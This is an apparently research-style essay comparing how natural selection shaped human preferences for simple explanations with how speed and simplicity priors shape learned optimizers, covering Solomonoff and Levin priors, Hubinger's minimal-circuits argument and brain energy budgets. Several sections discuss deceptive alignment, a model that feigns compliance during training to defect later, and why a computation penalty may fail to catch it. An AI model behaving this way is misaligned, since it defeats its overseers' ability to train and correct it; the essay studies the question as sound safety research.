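# Natural selection and the human preference for simple explanations: evidence and its bearing on learned optimizers

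## The argument from human evolution and the terms it uses

Occam's razor is the rule that one should choose the simplest of the explanations that fit the facts equally well. Philosophers and scientists have recommended it for centuries, and psychologists find that people who have never heard of it often follow it. Human brains evolved under natural selection, which penalised animals that reacted slowly or used too much energy. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their makers intend, see a parallel with machine learning. If a process that favoured speed and low energy use produced minds that favour simplicity, then a training process that rewards fast computation might also produce a system that seeks something other than fast computation. The parallel bears on one proposed safeguard against deceptive AI, and it depends on several claims about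 brains, people and algorithms, any of which could be false.

Take a forager in a lean season whose brother has been exhausted for weeks and is losing weight. The band moves on in the morning, so there is little time to think, and somebody has to find the food that keeps every brain in the band running. One illness could account for both symptoms. So could two unrelated troubles, say bad sleep for the exhaustion and a separate complaint for the weight loss. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, use the same pair of symptoms in a modern patient named Chris, with chronic fatigue syndrome as the single cause. Most people go for the single cause. When Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, gave students a similar puzzle about a sick alien and told them nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose one disease over two. The reasons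 they wrote down were mostly that one disease was simpler, or enough, or more likely. (People need not know why they prefer what they prefer, of course.)

The argument from cases like this one has four steps:

1. Natural selection penalised brains that were slow or used too much energy.
2. The minds it produced rank explanations by how simple they are, and not by how little computation they need.
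3. So a process can penalise the cost of what it produces while the product does not apply that penalty to what it finds in its turn.
4. Trained AI systems may be alike in this: training that rewards speed could yield a system whose own search for answers ignores speed.

The idea that people rank explanations by simplicity has long had support. Newton told natural philosophers to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient, on the ground that "nature is pleased with simplicity", and Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, reviewed research on the idea that simplicity drives a wide range of cognitive processes. The other half of step 2, that people do not rank explanations by how little computation they take, is harder to establish. The forager's case is no evidence for it, because one illness is easier to state than two and also, as far as anyone can tell, no harder to reason with.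 Someone who cared only about saving effort might well pick it too. Distinguishing the two preferences requires explanations that are short but laborious to reason with, or long but quick.

### Short programs and fast programs

Computer science can make that contrast exact by treating an explanation as a program, a list of instructions that produces predictions when a computer runs it. Its description length is the number of bits needed to write the program in a given language, and its running time is the number of computing steps the program takes to give its answer. Bogosort, a joke algorithm, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. It is extremely slow, but *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) suggests that it is probably the shortest sorting program. A lookup table, which lists every possible question with its answer, is very long but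 quick to consult.

A prior is the weight that a reasoner or a learning algorithm gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with a shorter description, and a speed prior gives more to those that take less computation. Lombrozo's students seem to have had something like a simplicity prior. In her later experiments, they needed disproportionate evidence to favor two diseases over one, as if they had given the single disease more weight from the start. But she measured simplicity by the number of causes, and an explanation with fewer causes doesn't necessarily have a shorter description in bits.

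The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger illustrates how the two priors differ in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). In his example, perfect spheres bounce around inside a cube, and during training most of them hit only their near neighbours. A simplicity prior favours one general rule for a collision between any two spheres, because restricting the rule to neighbours would take extra instructions. Checking only the neighbours takes much less computation, so a speed prior favours that instead, and the resulting model fails once the spheres begin to mix.

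"Speed prior" refers to a family of priors that penalize computation. Some count the steps a program takes on its worst input, some average the steps over inputs, and others describe the computation as a circuit and count its gates or the longest chain of gates from input to output. Many also penalize program length, because favoring short running time alone strongly enough produces a lookup table. The capitalized "Speed Prior" is the version by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Roughly as Demski describes it in *exorcizing the speed prior*, it penalizes doubling a program's running time as much as adding one bit to its length.

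### Outer processes and inner searches

An outer process, such as natural selection or gradient descent, selects or trains a system. Gradient descent is the standard way of training a neural network, through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. If the resulting system runs its own search for a plan, an explanation or a program, that is an inner search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for whatever scores well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because the search for a way to keep water in the bottle was done by its designer. A trained model that runs this kind of internal search is a learned optimizer, for which the paper coined the term "mesa-optimizer".

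Hubinger and colleagues use human beings as their illustration. To a first approximation, evolution selected organisms for how well they spread their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow the heuristics that evolution gave them. Human brains also pursue goals by search, so they can do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. People may also decide to have no children, and so do poorly by the standard evolution selected for. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they mean this as an evocative analogy and only to some extent as an existence proof.

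That illustration is about goals, while the four-step argument is about the narrower question of what standard an inner search uses to rank its candidates. A person could care only about spreading genes and still judge explanations by their simplicity. Hubinger made much the same distinction in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which ends by suggesting that a learned search process might be dangerous in itself, apart from any learned objective.

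Alignment writers disagree about what counts as search, and so about whether the forager who thinks "it must be one illness" has searched for anything. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* counts only a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. In the discussion under the post, its author doubts that people do much of this, and suggests that they may weigh a few dozen possibilities and get the rest from abstraction and analogy. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses "search" for any general method of solving problems, including abstraction and analogy. The four steps require only that people compare candidate explanations, however few, by some standard, which is less than either definition requires.

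### Three kinds of cost

The forager's thinking has three kinds of cost. Running cost is the energy and time it takes to keep and operate the mind as a whole, whether or not the brother is ill. Search cost is the computation it takes to find an explanation, such as going through the illnesses the forager knows and trying to remember who looked like this last winter. Use cost is the computation it takes to draw a prediction from that explanation, such as whether the brother will be able to walk tomorrow.

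A low value for one of these is weak evidence that the others are low. The central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on a single page, as Hubinger points out, but quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate, so a theory with a short description can take a great deal of computation to use. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) describes how scientists sometimes preferred a more complex theory because it made the calculations easier, and argues that people in general prefer the simpler hypothesis only when it is also easier to process. If that is right, step 2 fails before the argument reaches AI. As for search, Demski suggests that people think as well as they do largely because their genes carry a great deal of compressed advice about how to search. Much of the search for good ways to think would then have happened over evolutionary history, and the forager benefits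 without repeating it.

The meaning of "cheap" therefore changes from step to step. Natural selection acted on the food and time that the whole brain uses, not separately on each thought. The claim about how people rank explanations is mostly about how long an explanation takes to use: people supposedly accept a simple one even where a clumsier one would give quicker predictions. Step 3 joins the two, but a penalty on the resources a system uses need not become a penalty on how slow its findings are to use. A system under time pressure gains by ending its search early, and the candidate that is quickest to find may be slow to use.

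For a trained network, "cheap" usually means using little computation per answer, and designers mostly set that amount in advance. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger notes that model size has traditionally put a hard cap on how long a model can run, whereas a speed prior would apply a softer pressure to use less computation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* considers a network limited to 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Training then looks for the parameters that perform best within those limits. This differs from the biological case because a network gains nothing from using fewer steps than a fixed cap allows, while a more efficient brain reduces the amount of food its owner needs.

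### Why the question matters for alignment

Deceptive alignment is the case of a model that behaves as its trainers want during training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. Such a model has extra thinking to do. In Hubinger's example, a model that wants gold coins must first work out that the way to get them in the long run is to do what the trainers want for now, while a model that simply wants what the trainers want can skip that step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), adds that the deceiver has to keep checking whether the moment to defect has come. This suggested penalising computation during training as a safeguard, since the deceptive model would be slower. The difference in speed may be small. Carlsmith supposes a network with just under 10,000 serial steps per input and guesses that deciding to play along takes ten or more of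 them, about 0.1% of the total. In 2019 Hubinger raised a different worry, that the fastest way to search for an algorithm need not find the fastest algorithm. If the trained model runs an inner search, the penalty may apply to the search but not to the algorithm it produces, which could be deceptive. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) does not fully accept the proof behind this worry. If the four-step argument is sound, though, humans are a real example of a penalty that applied to the search but not to its result.

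### The brain as a speed prior

The same human case can also support nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger notes that a brain, compared with a computer, has a huge amount of memory close at hand but works through sequential steps very slowly. An algorithm that stores many bits therefore suits a brain better than one that needs a long chain of steps. If we treat this architecture as a prior over the algorithms a brain can learn, it heavily favours fast ones. A healer who recognises an illness at a glance, from the memory of a hundred earlier patients, fits that description rather well.

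Hubinger wrote the post as a dialogue between a case for speed priors and a case against them. The remark about brains belongs to the case for, which concludes that, to the extent that humans turned out well in their values and their ability to generalise, one should like the kind of prior that made them. Hubinger's reply disputes that conclusion but not the description of the brain. Hubinger argues that it is not clear that anyone should like the human prior once all the hard-coded bits that give rise to human values are removed. Hubinger grants that brains are fairly strong evidence that a speed-weighted learner has the potential to solve complex tasks, but warns that nobody knows how much of the success comes from the speed part. Later, Hubinger suggests why brains might be like this. Energy efficiency is closely tied to speed, so a speed prior should suit anything that selection has made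 energy-efficient.

On this reading, the penalty did pass from natural selection into the way brains learn. But the two readings may partly concern different things, since Hubinger's remark is about the algorithms a brain can easily learn and run, while step 2 is about which account of the symptoms a person judges to be better. A physicist whose brain recognises faces from a vast store of memories can still want one equation for everything. "Speed" is also ambiguous. Slow serial processing penalises long chains of steps, but energy use depends on something closer to the total number of operations, and billions of cells working in parallel can finish in few steps and still use a lot of energy.

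Hubinger's post has material for both readings. Besides the remark about brains, it repeats the claim that a fast inner search will favour simple algorithms, because these are the easiest to specify and so probably the easiest to find. Together, the two passages suggest a third possibility, that people favour simple explanations because serial thought takes them a lot of effort and a hurried search saves effort by favouring simplicity.

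One can also restate the remark as a claim about natural selection. On this version, selection for reproductive success acted like a speed prior because it kept brains with local memory and slow serial processing, and engineers who trained AI systems under a similar prior might get goals similar to human ones. But speed was again only one influence on human goals. Genes and culture supply so much more information about what people value that the right goals could be very rare even among systems selected for speed. This version also places the speed prior in the outer process instead of the inner search, which mostly removes the conflict with the four-step argument, because natural selection already penalises slow brains in step 1.

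*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises a complication for either reading. Whatever evolution passes on through the genes has to fit into the genome, so evolution selected for short descriptions as well as for speed and efficiency. Current neural networks have no such bottleneck. The human preference for simplicity might therefore come from a penalty on description length that did reach the inner search. If so, it would be little evidence about whether a penalty on time can reach it too.

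## Theory: simple programs, fast programs and the searches that find them

A typical IQ test question is which number comes after 2, 4, 6 and 8. The expected answer is 10, but 250 also fits, because the formula n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of n and 250 for the fifth. Schmidhuber uses this puzzle in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* to introduce the work of Ray Solomonoff, who set out in the 1960s to justify choosing the simple answer mathematically. Infinitely many rules fit the four numbers, so anyone who answers 10 is relying on a prior. Some priors favor short rules and others favor rules that are quick to compute, and it is not obvious which kind a mind under time pressure would end up with.

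### Length, time and the exchange rate between them

Solomonoff's prior treats a program as a sequence of coin tosses. A particular 3-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, and in general a program's weight is its probability of coming up, 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves it. The prior probability of some data is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print those data. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a program that needs a trillion years counts for as much as one of the same length that needs a second. This also means that no algorithm can compute the prior exactly, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print something later.

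Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds a charge for time:

Kt = length + log2(time)

Doubling a program's running time raises its Kt by as much as adding one bit to its length. A prior built on Kt gives each program the weight 2^(−Kt), which equals 2^(−length) divided by the running time.

Suppose two programs have made the same predictions so far. Program A is 200 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, while program B is 230 bits long and runs for 2^5. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, A takes about 18 minutes and B takes 32 billionths of a second. Solomonoff's weighting gives A 2^30 times the weight of B, roughly a billion, because B is 30 bits longer. On Levin's measure, A's total is 200 + 40 = 240 and B's is 230 + 5 = 235, and B's lower total gives it 32 times the weight of A.

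Despite its name, Schmidhuber's Speed Prior favours A. The prior can be pictured as a guessing procedure in which a computer first tosses a coin to set a time budget, with each doubling of the budget half as likely. It then tosses more coins to write a program bit by bit, and each new bit halves the remaining time. A long program is therefore unlikely both because the coins must land on exactly its bits and because the initial budget must be large enough to leave sufficient time after all the halvings. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that each program's weight is 2^(−2 × length) divided by the time, up to a constant factor. Demski's summary, that one bit of length counts as much as one doubling of time, fits Levin's Kt exactly but understates how heavily the Speed Prior penalises length.

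| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff: 2^(−length) | 2^(−200) | 2^(−230) | A by 2^30 |
| Levin: 2^(−length) / time | 2^(−240) | 2^(−235) | B by 2^5 |
| Speed Prior: about 2^(−2 × length) / time | 2^(−440) | 2^(−465) | A by 2^25 |
| Time alone: 1 / time | 2^(−40) | 2^(−5) | B by 2^35 |

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presents the prior as a new simplicity measure, while *The New AI* describes it as based on the fastest way of describing objects, not the shortest. Both descriptions are fair. A program's length stays fixed while its running time grows with the amount of data it has to produce, so in the long run only the fastest programs keep any weight. In the example, A's shorter length raises its weight relative to B's by a factor of 2^60, and its slowness lowers it by a factor of only 2^35. If both programs had to keep predicting and A became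 more than 2^60 times slower than B, B would have the greater weight.

This makes step 2 of the argument harder to test than it looks. Someone who picks the short, slow explanation might be ignoring computation, or might be giving it little weight relative to length. A single choice like the one between A and B isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would need to keep the lengths fixed, make the slow explanation slower and slower, and see whether the person ever switches.

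A reasoner who follows a speed prior can predict well. Filan and colleagues considered data that some program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. If the data has no randomness, the number of mistakes a predictor makes using the Levin-type prior grows at most with the logarithm of the number of predictions, so going from a thousand predictions to a million roughly doubles the bound. Schmidhuber's prior does as well on such data, but for data with randomness Filan and colleagues could prove a useful bound only for the Levin-type prior.

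But a predictor that favours fast programs is not itself fast. Their methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the other, and they prove that no method can compute either in polynomial time on all inputs. If the predictor were fast, a fast program could run it and always print the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor should make few mistakes on this sequence, because a fast program generates it, but it would get every symbol wrong.

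Properly weighting explanations by how little computation they take to use itself requires a great deal of computation, and no algorithm can properly weight them by length. A forager with limited time can do neither. If natural selection penalised computation, it probably produced a rough substitute, but we can't tell from the formulas which explanations that substitute would favour.

A and B also make the conflict between short and fast programs look more regular than it is. A comment under *exorcizing the speed prior* gives the example of solving a system of linear equations. Trying every possible solution takes time exponential in the number of unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which combines equations until one unknown is left, takes polynomial time and is also a short program. Where such a method exists, preferring short programs sacrifices very little speed.

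### Penalising time alone

The last row of the table leaves out length. Suppose a learner sees the numbers from 1 to 1,000, each labeled "odd" or "even", and the only penalty is on running time. If consulting a lookup table takes one step and applying a rule takes two, the lookup table has the lower penalty, whatever its size. But it has no entry for 1,001. There are 2^20 ways, about a million, to extend it to the next twenty numbers, and all are equally quick to consult, so the time penalty gives no reason to prefer the correct one. A penalty on length does, because a single short rule covers both the numbers the learner has seen and the ones it hasn't.

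*Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a less extreme version of the same failure. Many programs contain a loop, an instruction to repeat something as often as necessary. A program runs faster if the repetitions are written out in full, because it doesn't have to check each time whether to continue. If the training cases never needed more than seven repetitions, a speed prior will favour a program with exactly seven, which fails on the first case that needs eight. Hubinger also notes that running time alone does not define a proper prior over programs, because the weights do not add up to a finite total, so some penalty on length is needed too.

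How quickly a table can be consulted depends on the machine. In a circuit of logic gates, a signal has to pass through more layers to reach the right entry of a bigger table, whereas a circuit can tell odd from even by checking the last binary digit, however long the number is. A commenter under Hubinger's post points out that the volume a signal can reach grows with the cube of the time available, so a table a thousand times larger takes at least about ten times as long to consult. Such physical limits also apply to brains, and a speed prior that included them would favor enormous tables less.

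There is also some evidence from real networks, but its interpretation is disputed. In double descent, performance on new data first improves as a network gets larger, then deteriorates until the network is about large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then improves again. If a larger network counts as a slower one, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing the size with the worst performance. Hubinger himself replies that this applies to total computation and not to depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A commenter objects that double-descent experiments mostly vary the width, which hardly changes the speed. That leaves a case against penalising total computation very hard, but not much of a case against penalising serial steps.

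### Why accuracy alone can favour simplicity

Natural selection also rewarded animals whose predictions came true, and this could have produced a taste for simplicity without any penalty on computation.

Suppose the exhausted brother has also lost weight. One illness causes this pair of symptoms 80% of the time. A vaguer hypothesis, that he has some combination of troubles, allows twenty different pairs of symptoms and gives each a probability of 5%. Both hypotheses fit, but the observation favours the specific one by 16 to 1, because the vague one spread its probability over nineteen other pairs that didn't occur. A rash would have counted against the specific hypothesis but not the vague one. A reasoner who simply follows the probabilities will therefore tend to prefer less flexible hypotheses. Piasini and colleagues have tested this account on human subjects.

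Statistical learning theory reaches a similar result without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the example of an underwater camera that counts passing seabass. The learner measures the size and brightness of the object in each labelled picture. It then searches a class of curves, such as all straight lines, for the one that separates seabass from everything else with the fewest mistakes on those pictures. If the class is so flexible that, for every possible labelling of the pictures, some curve in it fits, then a good fit is no evidence that the chosen curve will work on new pictures.

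The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points into "seabass" and "other" in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The central theorem of the field is that the number of mistakes in training is a reliable guide to the number on new pictures, for every curve in the class at once, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The possible gap grows roughly with the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of training pictures. Quadrupling the VC dimension therefore doubles the gap, and it takes four times as many pictures to bring the gap back down. Anyone who wants the guarantee has a reason to keep the class simple, and Sterkenburg stresses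 that this reason does not depend on the world being simple.

It is a reason for a particular kind of simplicity, however, because flexibility is a property of a class of hypotheses and not of a single one. A class that contains only a few very intricate curves has a low VC dimension, while the class of sine waves, which has a single adjustable number, has an infinite VC dimension. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the related point that the theorem Blumer and colleagues published as "Occam's Razor" is sound but does not imply that one should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well. That preference is what most people mean by the razor, and it is the one Lombrozo's students showed.

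Sterkenburg's newer argument gets closer to that. The learner arranges classes in a sequence, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, then cubic ones, and chooses the curve that minimizes training error plus a penalty for the flexibility of its class. If a line and a cubic fit equally well, the learner picks the line. The penalty also depends on weights that the learner gives the classes in advance, so the learner still has to choose a prior to some extent. Sterkenburg explicitly sets computation aside, and the result does not involve running time.

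If people prefer simple explanations because simplicity helped them predict, the four-step argument loses some of its force. Selection would have rewarded accuracy as well as economy. That is compatible with step 3, but the preference would show only that the reward for accuracy reached the inner search, and we still wouldn't know whether the cost penalty did.

Coding theory also links simplicity to probability. Claude Shannon showed that the efficient code for an event of probability p has log2(1/p) bits, so common events get short codes. If an illness affects one person in 1,024, naming it takes 10 bits. Two independent complaints that each affect one person in 16 take 4 bits each, or 8 in total. The two complaints together are therefore a shorter explanation than the single illness, and four times as likely, although counting causes would favor the single illness.

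Chater used this correspondence in 1996 to reconcile two old theories of perception, that people see the simplest reading of an image and that they see the likeliest. The two readings coincide when code lengths match the probabilities. Chater and Vitányi say in *Simplicity* that under quite general conditions the shortest code for the data is also the most probable, provided one starts from a Solomonoff-style prior, which is a strong assumption. *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011) objects that the claim of equivalence confuses subjective with objective probabilities. The formula turns any code lengths into probabilities, but these are degrees of belief and need not match how often things happen. The forager whose codes don't follow the real frequencies of illness will choose the simplest reading over the likeliest.

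### Simple in which language?

A description's length in bits is meaningful only relative to a language. The philosopher Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which fairies have a short description and everything else takes many words to describe. Someone who based a simplicity prior on that language would start out nearly certain that fairies exist.

The choice of language changes the length of a description by at most a constant. If a program of 100 bits can translate one language into the other, then no description needs to be more than 100 bits longer in the second than in the first. The constant becomes unimportant with enough data, but everyday explanations are short and the data are few, so it can easily decide which explanation is simpler. A was only 30 bits shorter than B, so a change of language worth 31 bits is enough to make B the shorter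 one. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that most concrete predictions about people depend on how the mind represents things, which is highly contentious. The VC dimension avoids this problem because it doesn't change when someone redescribes the hypotheses, but for the same reason it can't rank one explanation against another.

Pruss would like a language whose words match the real divisions in nature, but points out that nobody starts with one, since discovering those divisions is much of the purpose of science. Scientific revolutions often consist of inventing a language in which the world is simpler to describe, then arguing from that simplicity to the truth of the new theory. Pruss proposes using a language that suits human nature, on the grounds that humans may have to trust their own nature to some extent, and that a good God who loves the truth would vindicate that trust.

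Natural selection is another possible source of such a language. Ancestors whose concepts made common and important things easy to express would have learned about them from fewer examples. An animal born with something like the fairy language would have learned about predators too late. This explains why the human language might suit food, illness and other people reasonably well. It gives much less reason to expect the language to suit quantum physics, the example Hubinger uses against speed priors.

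A preference for simplicity can also contain a hidden penalty on time. Suppose evolution has equipped the brain with a fast, built-in routine for recognising faces, or for working out what another person wants. Calling such a routine takes very few bits in the brain's own language, and running it takes very little time, so an explanation made of these routines will be both short and quick to run. "He is angry with you" is a short explanation for a human being and an easy one to reason with, though a programmer would need a great deal of code to write it from scratch. A person who ranks explanations purely by their length in this language could still be favouring fast ones, because selection for speed helped determine which things have short names.

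### Are minimal circuits deceptive?

The time penalties discussed so far apply directly to hypotheses, whereas Hubinger's 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers a penalty on a program that searches for other programs. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued that selecting for simplicity can produce deceptive programs in the limit, but had left open whether selecting for speed can. The hopeful conjecture was that the fastest program for a task is never deceptive. Hubinger represents a program as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and treats the minimal circuit, the smallest one that does the task well enough, as the fastest.

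The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that for some collection of tasks, the minimal circuit (the smallest one that reaches a given average score over the whole collection) searches for a good policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. Tasks like "classify this image from these training examples" might qualify, because people solve them by machine learning. The second assumption is that the search finds a deceptive policy for at least one task in the collection.

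Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one big task. Each round starts with a random draw of one old task, whose situations, available actions and rewards apply until the round is over. Scoring well on the big task means scoring well on average over the old ones, which is the same condition that singled out the original circuit. That circuit is therefore also the minimal circuit for the big task. It behaves deceptively whenever the bad task comes up, so if the assumptions hold, there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive, and the conjecture is false.

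The designers rewarded the circuit for being small, and nobody rewarded it for finding small circuits in its turn.

One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search. It needs only a circuit that is minimal for the collection and deceptive on one member of it, and any other property could take the place of deception. The reverse implication is trivial, because a single task is a collection of one, so the commenter concludes that the questions about collections and single tasks are equivalent. Hubinger agrees that the proof is more general than the post suggests, and answers that the part about search is there to make the assumptions plausible. That's a fair answer, but it means the formal proof shows only that bundling tasks together doesn't affect whether minimal circuits can be deceptive. Whether a minimal circuit would be deceptive on any of the tasks depends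 on the informal argument about search.

A second commenter disputes that story, arguing that the fastest program should have the best policy hard-coded rather than search for it. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but the fastest program doesn't have to be one that people could find. If selecting for speed removes every unnecessary step, it should remove the search too and leave only its result. For several tasks, the program could first check which task it faces and then run the stored policy for that one.

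Hubinger replies that storage adds to a circuit's size, so a giant lookup table wouldn't be a minimal circuit. According to a footnote in the post, the minimal circuit for a few problems probably is a table. But every additional problem makes the table bigger, while a learning algorithm needs only a constant amount of time for each problem, so at some point the learning algorithm becomes more efficient. Hubinger's example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are far too many such functions to store an answer for each, and something like gradient descent is probably the best one can do.

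The commenter accepts this for tables but still expects a combination of very good heuristics to beat learning from scratch. The exchange ends without agreement on this point, though the commenter seems to me to have the better argument where speed is the actual criterion. A circuit that stores a thousand heuristics is big, but it may still answer quickly. Storing them is a problem only if size counts, and in *Musings on the Speed Prior* Hubinger calls the number of gates a type of description length. The case for an inner search is therefore strongest when the outer process penalises size, and weaker when it penalises only time.

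Even if the argument is correct, Hubinger says the counterexample might fail under a measure that also rewarded the circuit for searching only among minimal circuits. One rule that would keep the parts minimal is that no gate may send its output to more than one place. A circuit that follows this rule can't share work between tasks, so it needs a separate piece for each one. If any piece is larger than necessary, so is the whole circuit, which means that the smallest such circuit has only minimal pieces. But the rule is severely limiting, because almost every useful circuit shares intermediate results. Even the small circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry normally does so.

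The same difficulty applies to simplicity as well as speed. Hubinger points out that the simplest search algorithm need not judge its candidates by the same standard of simplicity by which it was selected. On that view, neither the shortness of the genome nor the brain's high energy use would explain why people prefer simple explanations.

### Where the steps of a search go

Simple bookkeeping shows how much pressure a penalty on time puts on the answer that a search finds. Suppose the search goes through n candidates. It spends m steps on producing each candidate, f steps on running it and l steps on scoring the result. At the end it runs the winner once more to get the answer, which takes f* steps. The total is

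n(m + f + l) + f*

The first part is the number of steps spent searching, and the second is the number spent running the winner. With 1,000 candidates, m = 1, f = 10, l = 2 and f* = 10, the total is 13,010 steps, of which running the winner takes 10. Finding a winner that runs twice as fast would save 5 steps, or about 0.04%, while stopping the search after 500 candidates would save about half.

The search has to run every candidate to test it, so the calculation isn't quite right to treat the winner's speed as separate from the speed of the other candidates. If the search considers only candidates that take 5 steps instead of 10, the total drops to 8,005, a saving of 38%, and the winner is fast too. A search could do this by abandoning any candidate that runs past a time limit. A penalty on the search's total computation therefore does exert some pressure towards fast answers, through the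 average candidate rather than the winner in particular. Similarly, a forager who tests explanations by thinking them through has a reason to skip those that take too long.

The strength of this pressure depends on how the steps are split between producing candidates and checking them. If producing a candidate takes 100 steps instead of 1, the total comes to 112,010, and halving the running time of every candidate saves only about 4%. Considering candidates that come to mind easily saves much more, and in Hubinger's view these tend to be simple. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a hurried search to end with a preference for simplicity, but it requires that producing candidates takes more steps than checking them.

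Dovetailing, a very basic method of searching through programs, shows the same dependence in an extreme form. Some programs never stop, so a search can't wait for each one to finish before starting the next. A dovetailing search instead runs the first program for a step, adds the second and runs both for a step, adds the third, and so on, until some program finishes with a correct result. If the programs are listed from shortest to longest, program A, with its 200 bits, joins at around round 2^200, because the number of programs doubles with every extra bit. It finishes 2^40 rounds later, long before program B joins at around round 2^230. The search therefore returns A, although B runs 2^35 times as fast.

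Schmidhuber's FAST, a different dovetailing search, works in phases. In phase i, it gives each program 2^(i − length) steps, so shorter programs get more time. B finishes in phase 235 and A not until phase 240, so FAST returns B. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so waiting for A would have taken about 32 times as long, the same ratio that Kt gives. Neither search was given a prior, but the way each divides its steps among the candidates acts as one. A small change in that division is enough to make a search account for running time instead of ignoring it.

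No brain or neural network could search like this, since even 2^235 steps are far more than any physical system could perform, and a real penalty on the computation used in searching would favour searches guided towards likely solutions. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* includes a caveat that applies to most of this literature: many of the arguments are high-level reasoning without formal proofs, and it's unclear how well their notions of speed apply to neural networks.

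Reusing the winner restores the pressure towards fast answers that a single search lacks. Suppose the search takes 13,000 steps and its result is then used 10,000 times, at 10 steps per use. The total is 113,000 steps, and a winner that runs twice as fast saves 50,000 of them, about 44%. Even if finding it doubled the length of the search, the saving would still be 37,000 steps. With these numbers, the steps spent using the result exceed those spent searching after 1,300 uses. The pressure should be weak for a diagnosis that matters for a few days and strong for a way of judging distances or reading faces, which a person uses all the time.

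Reuse also spreads the computation of a long search over many uses. In the example, the search averages only 1.3 steps per use. Hubinger makes this point about deceptive models in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A model that can store its conclusion about what the trainers want only has to look it up each time instead of working it out again, so even the small slowdown in Carlsmith's estimate would shrink.

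This matters only if later uses affect what the outer process selects. Under natural selection they did, at least within a lifetime, because a hunter who tracked animals by a slow method lost time on every hunt. When a trained network searches afresh for each input and discards the result, the result has no later uses, and f* appears only once in a sum of 13,010.

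## Biological evidence: what natural selection charged for

Step 1 of the argument combines two rather different penalties from natural selection, one on slow brains and one on energy-hungry brains. A hunter with a slow tracking method loses time only when there is something to track, whereas a hunter with a large brain needs more food every day. Biologists have measured the energy penalty much better than the time penalty.

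### The energy it takes to keep a brain

An adult human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its resting energy, according to a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), *The metabolic costs of cognition*. It runs on about 17 watts. Most mammals use 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes use about 8%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

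The brain's share of the body's energy is highest in childhood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) used brain scans to track the brain's consumption of glucose, its main fuel, from birth to adulthood. At the peak, the brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of a child's daily energy needs. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) puts the peak at age four or five, when children's bodies hardly grow. Researchers had previously believed it came at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Kuzawa's team takes the overlap between peak brain consumption and slow growth as support for the idea that human children grow slowly because their brains leave too little energy for growth. If that is right, a big brain also means several extra years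 in which parents have to feed a child who may still die before having children.

Much of the brain's energy goes on signals. Every signal lets sodium into a neuron, which must then pump it out to keep its sodium level low. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated that in rodents the impulses neurons send use 47% of the signalling energy and the responses of the receiving cells use 34%. But they took one number from the squid's giant nerve fibre, where an impulse lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. In the mammalian cortex, an impulse lets in only 1.24 times the minimum, so Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, cut the impulses' share to 21% and raised the receiving cells' share to 50%. An excess of 24% leaves little energy to save,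 as one would expect if selection had long acted against wasted energy.

Levy and Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex spends about 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation. Jamadar and colleagues report that long-range communication uses up to 35 times as much energy as computation in local circuits. A speed prior that counts steps would not reflect this difference, because it counts a step the same wherever its input comes from. A brain can save energy by keeping the information it needs nearby. This fits Hubinger's remark that brains resemble a speed prior with plenty of local memory, although the reason here is energy rather than speed.

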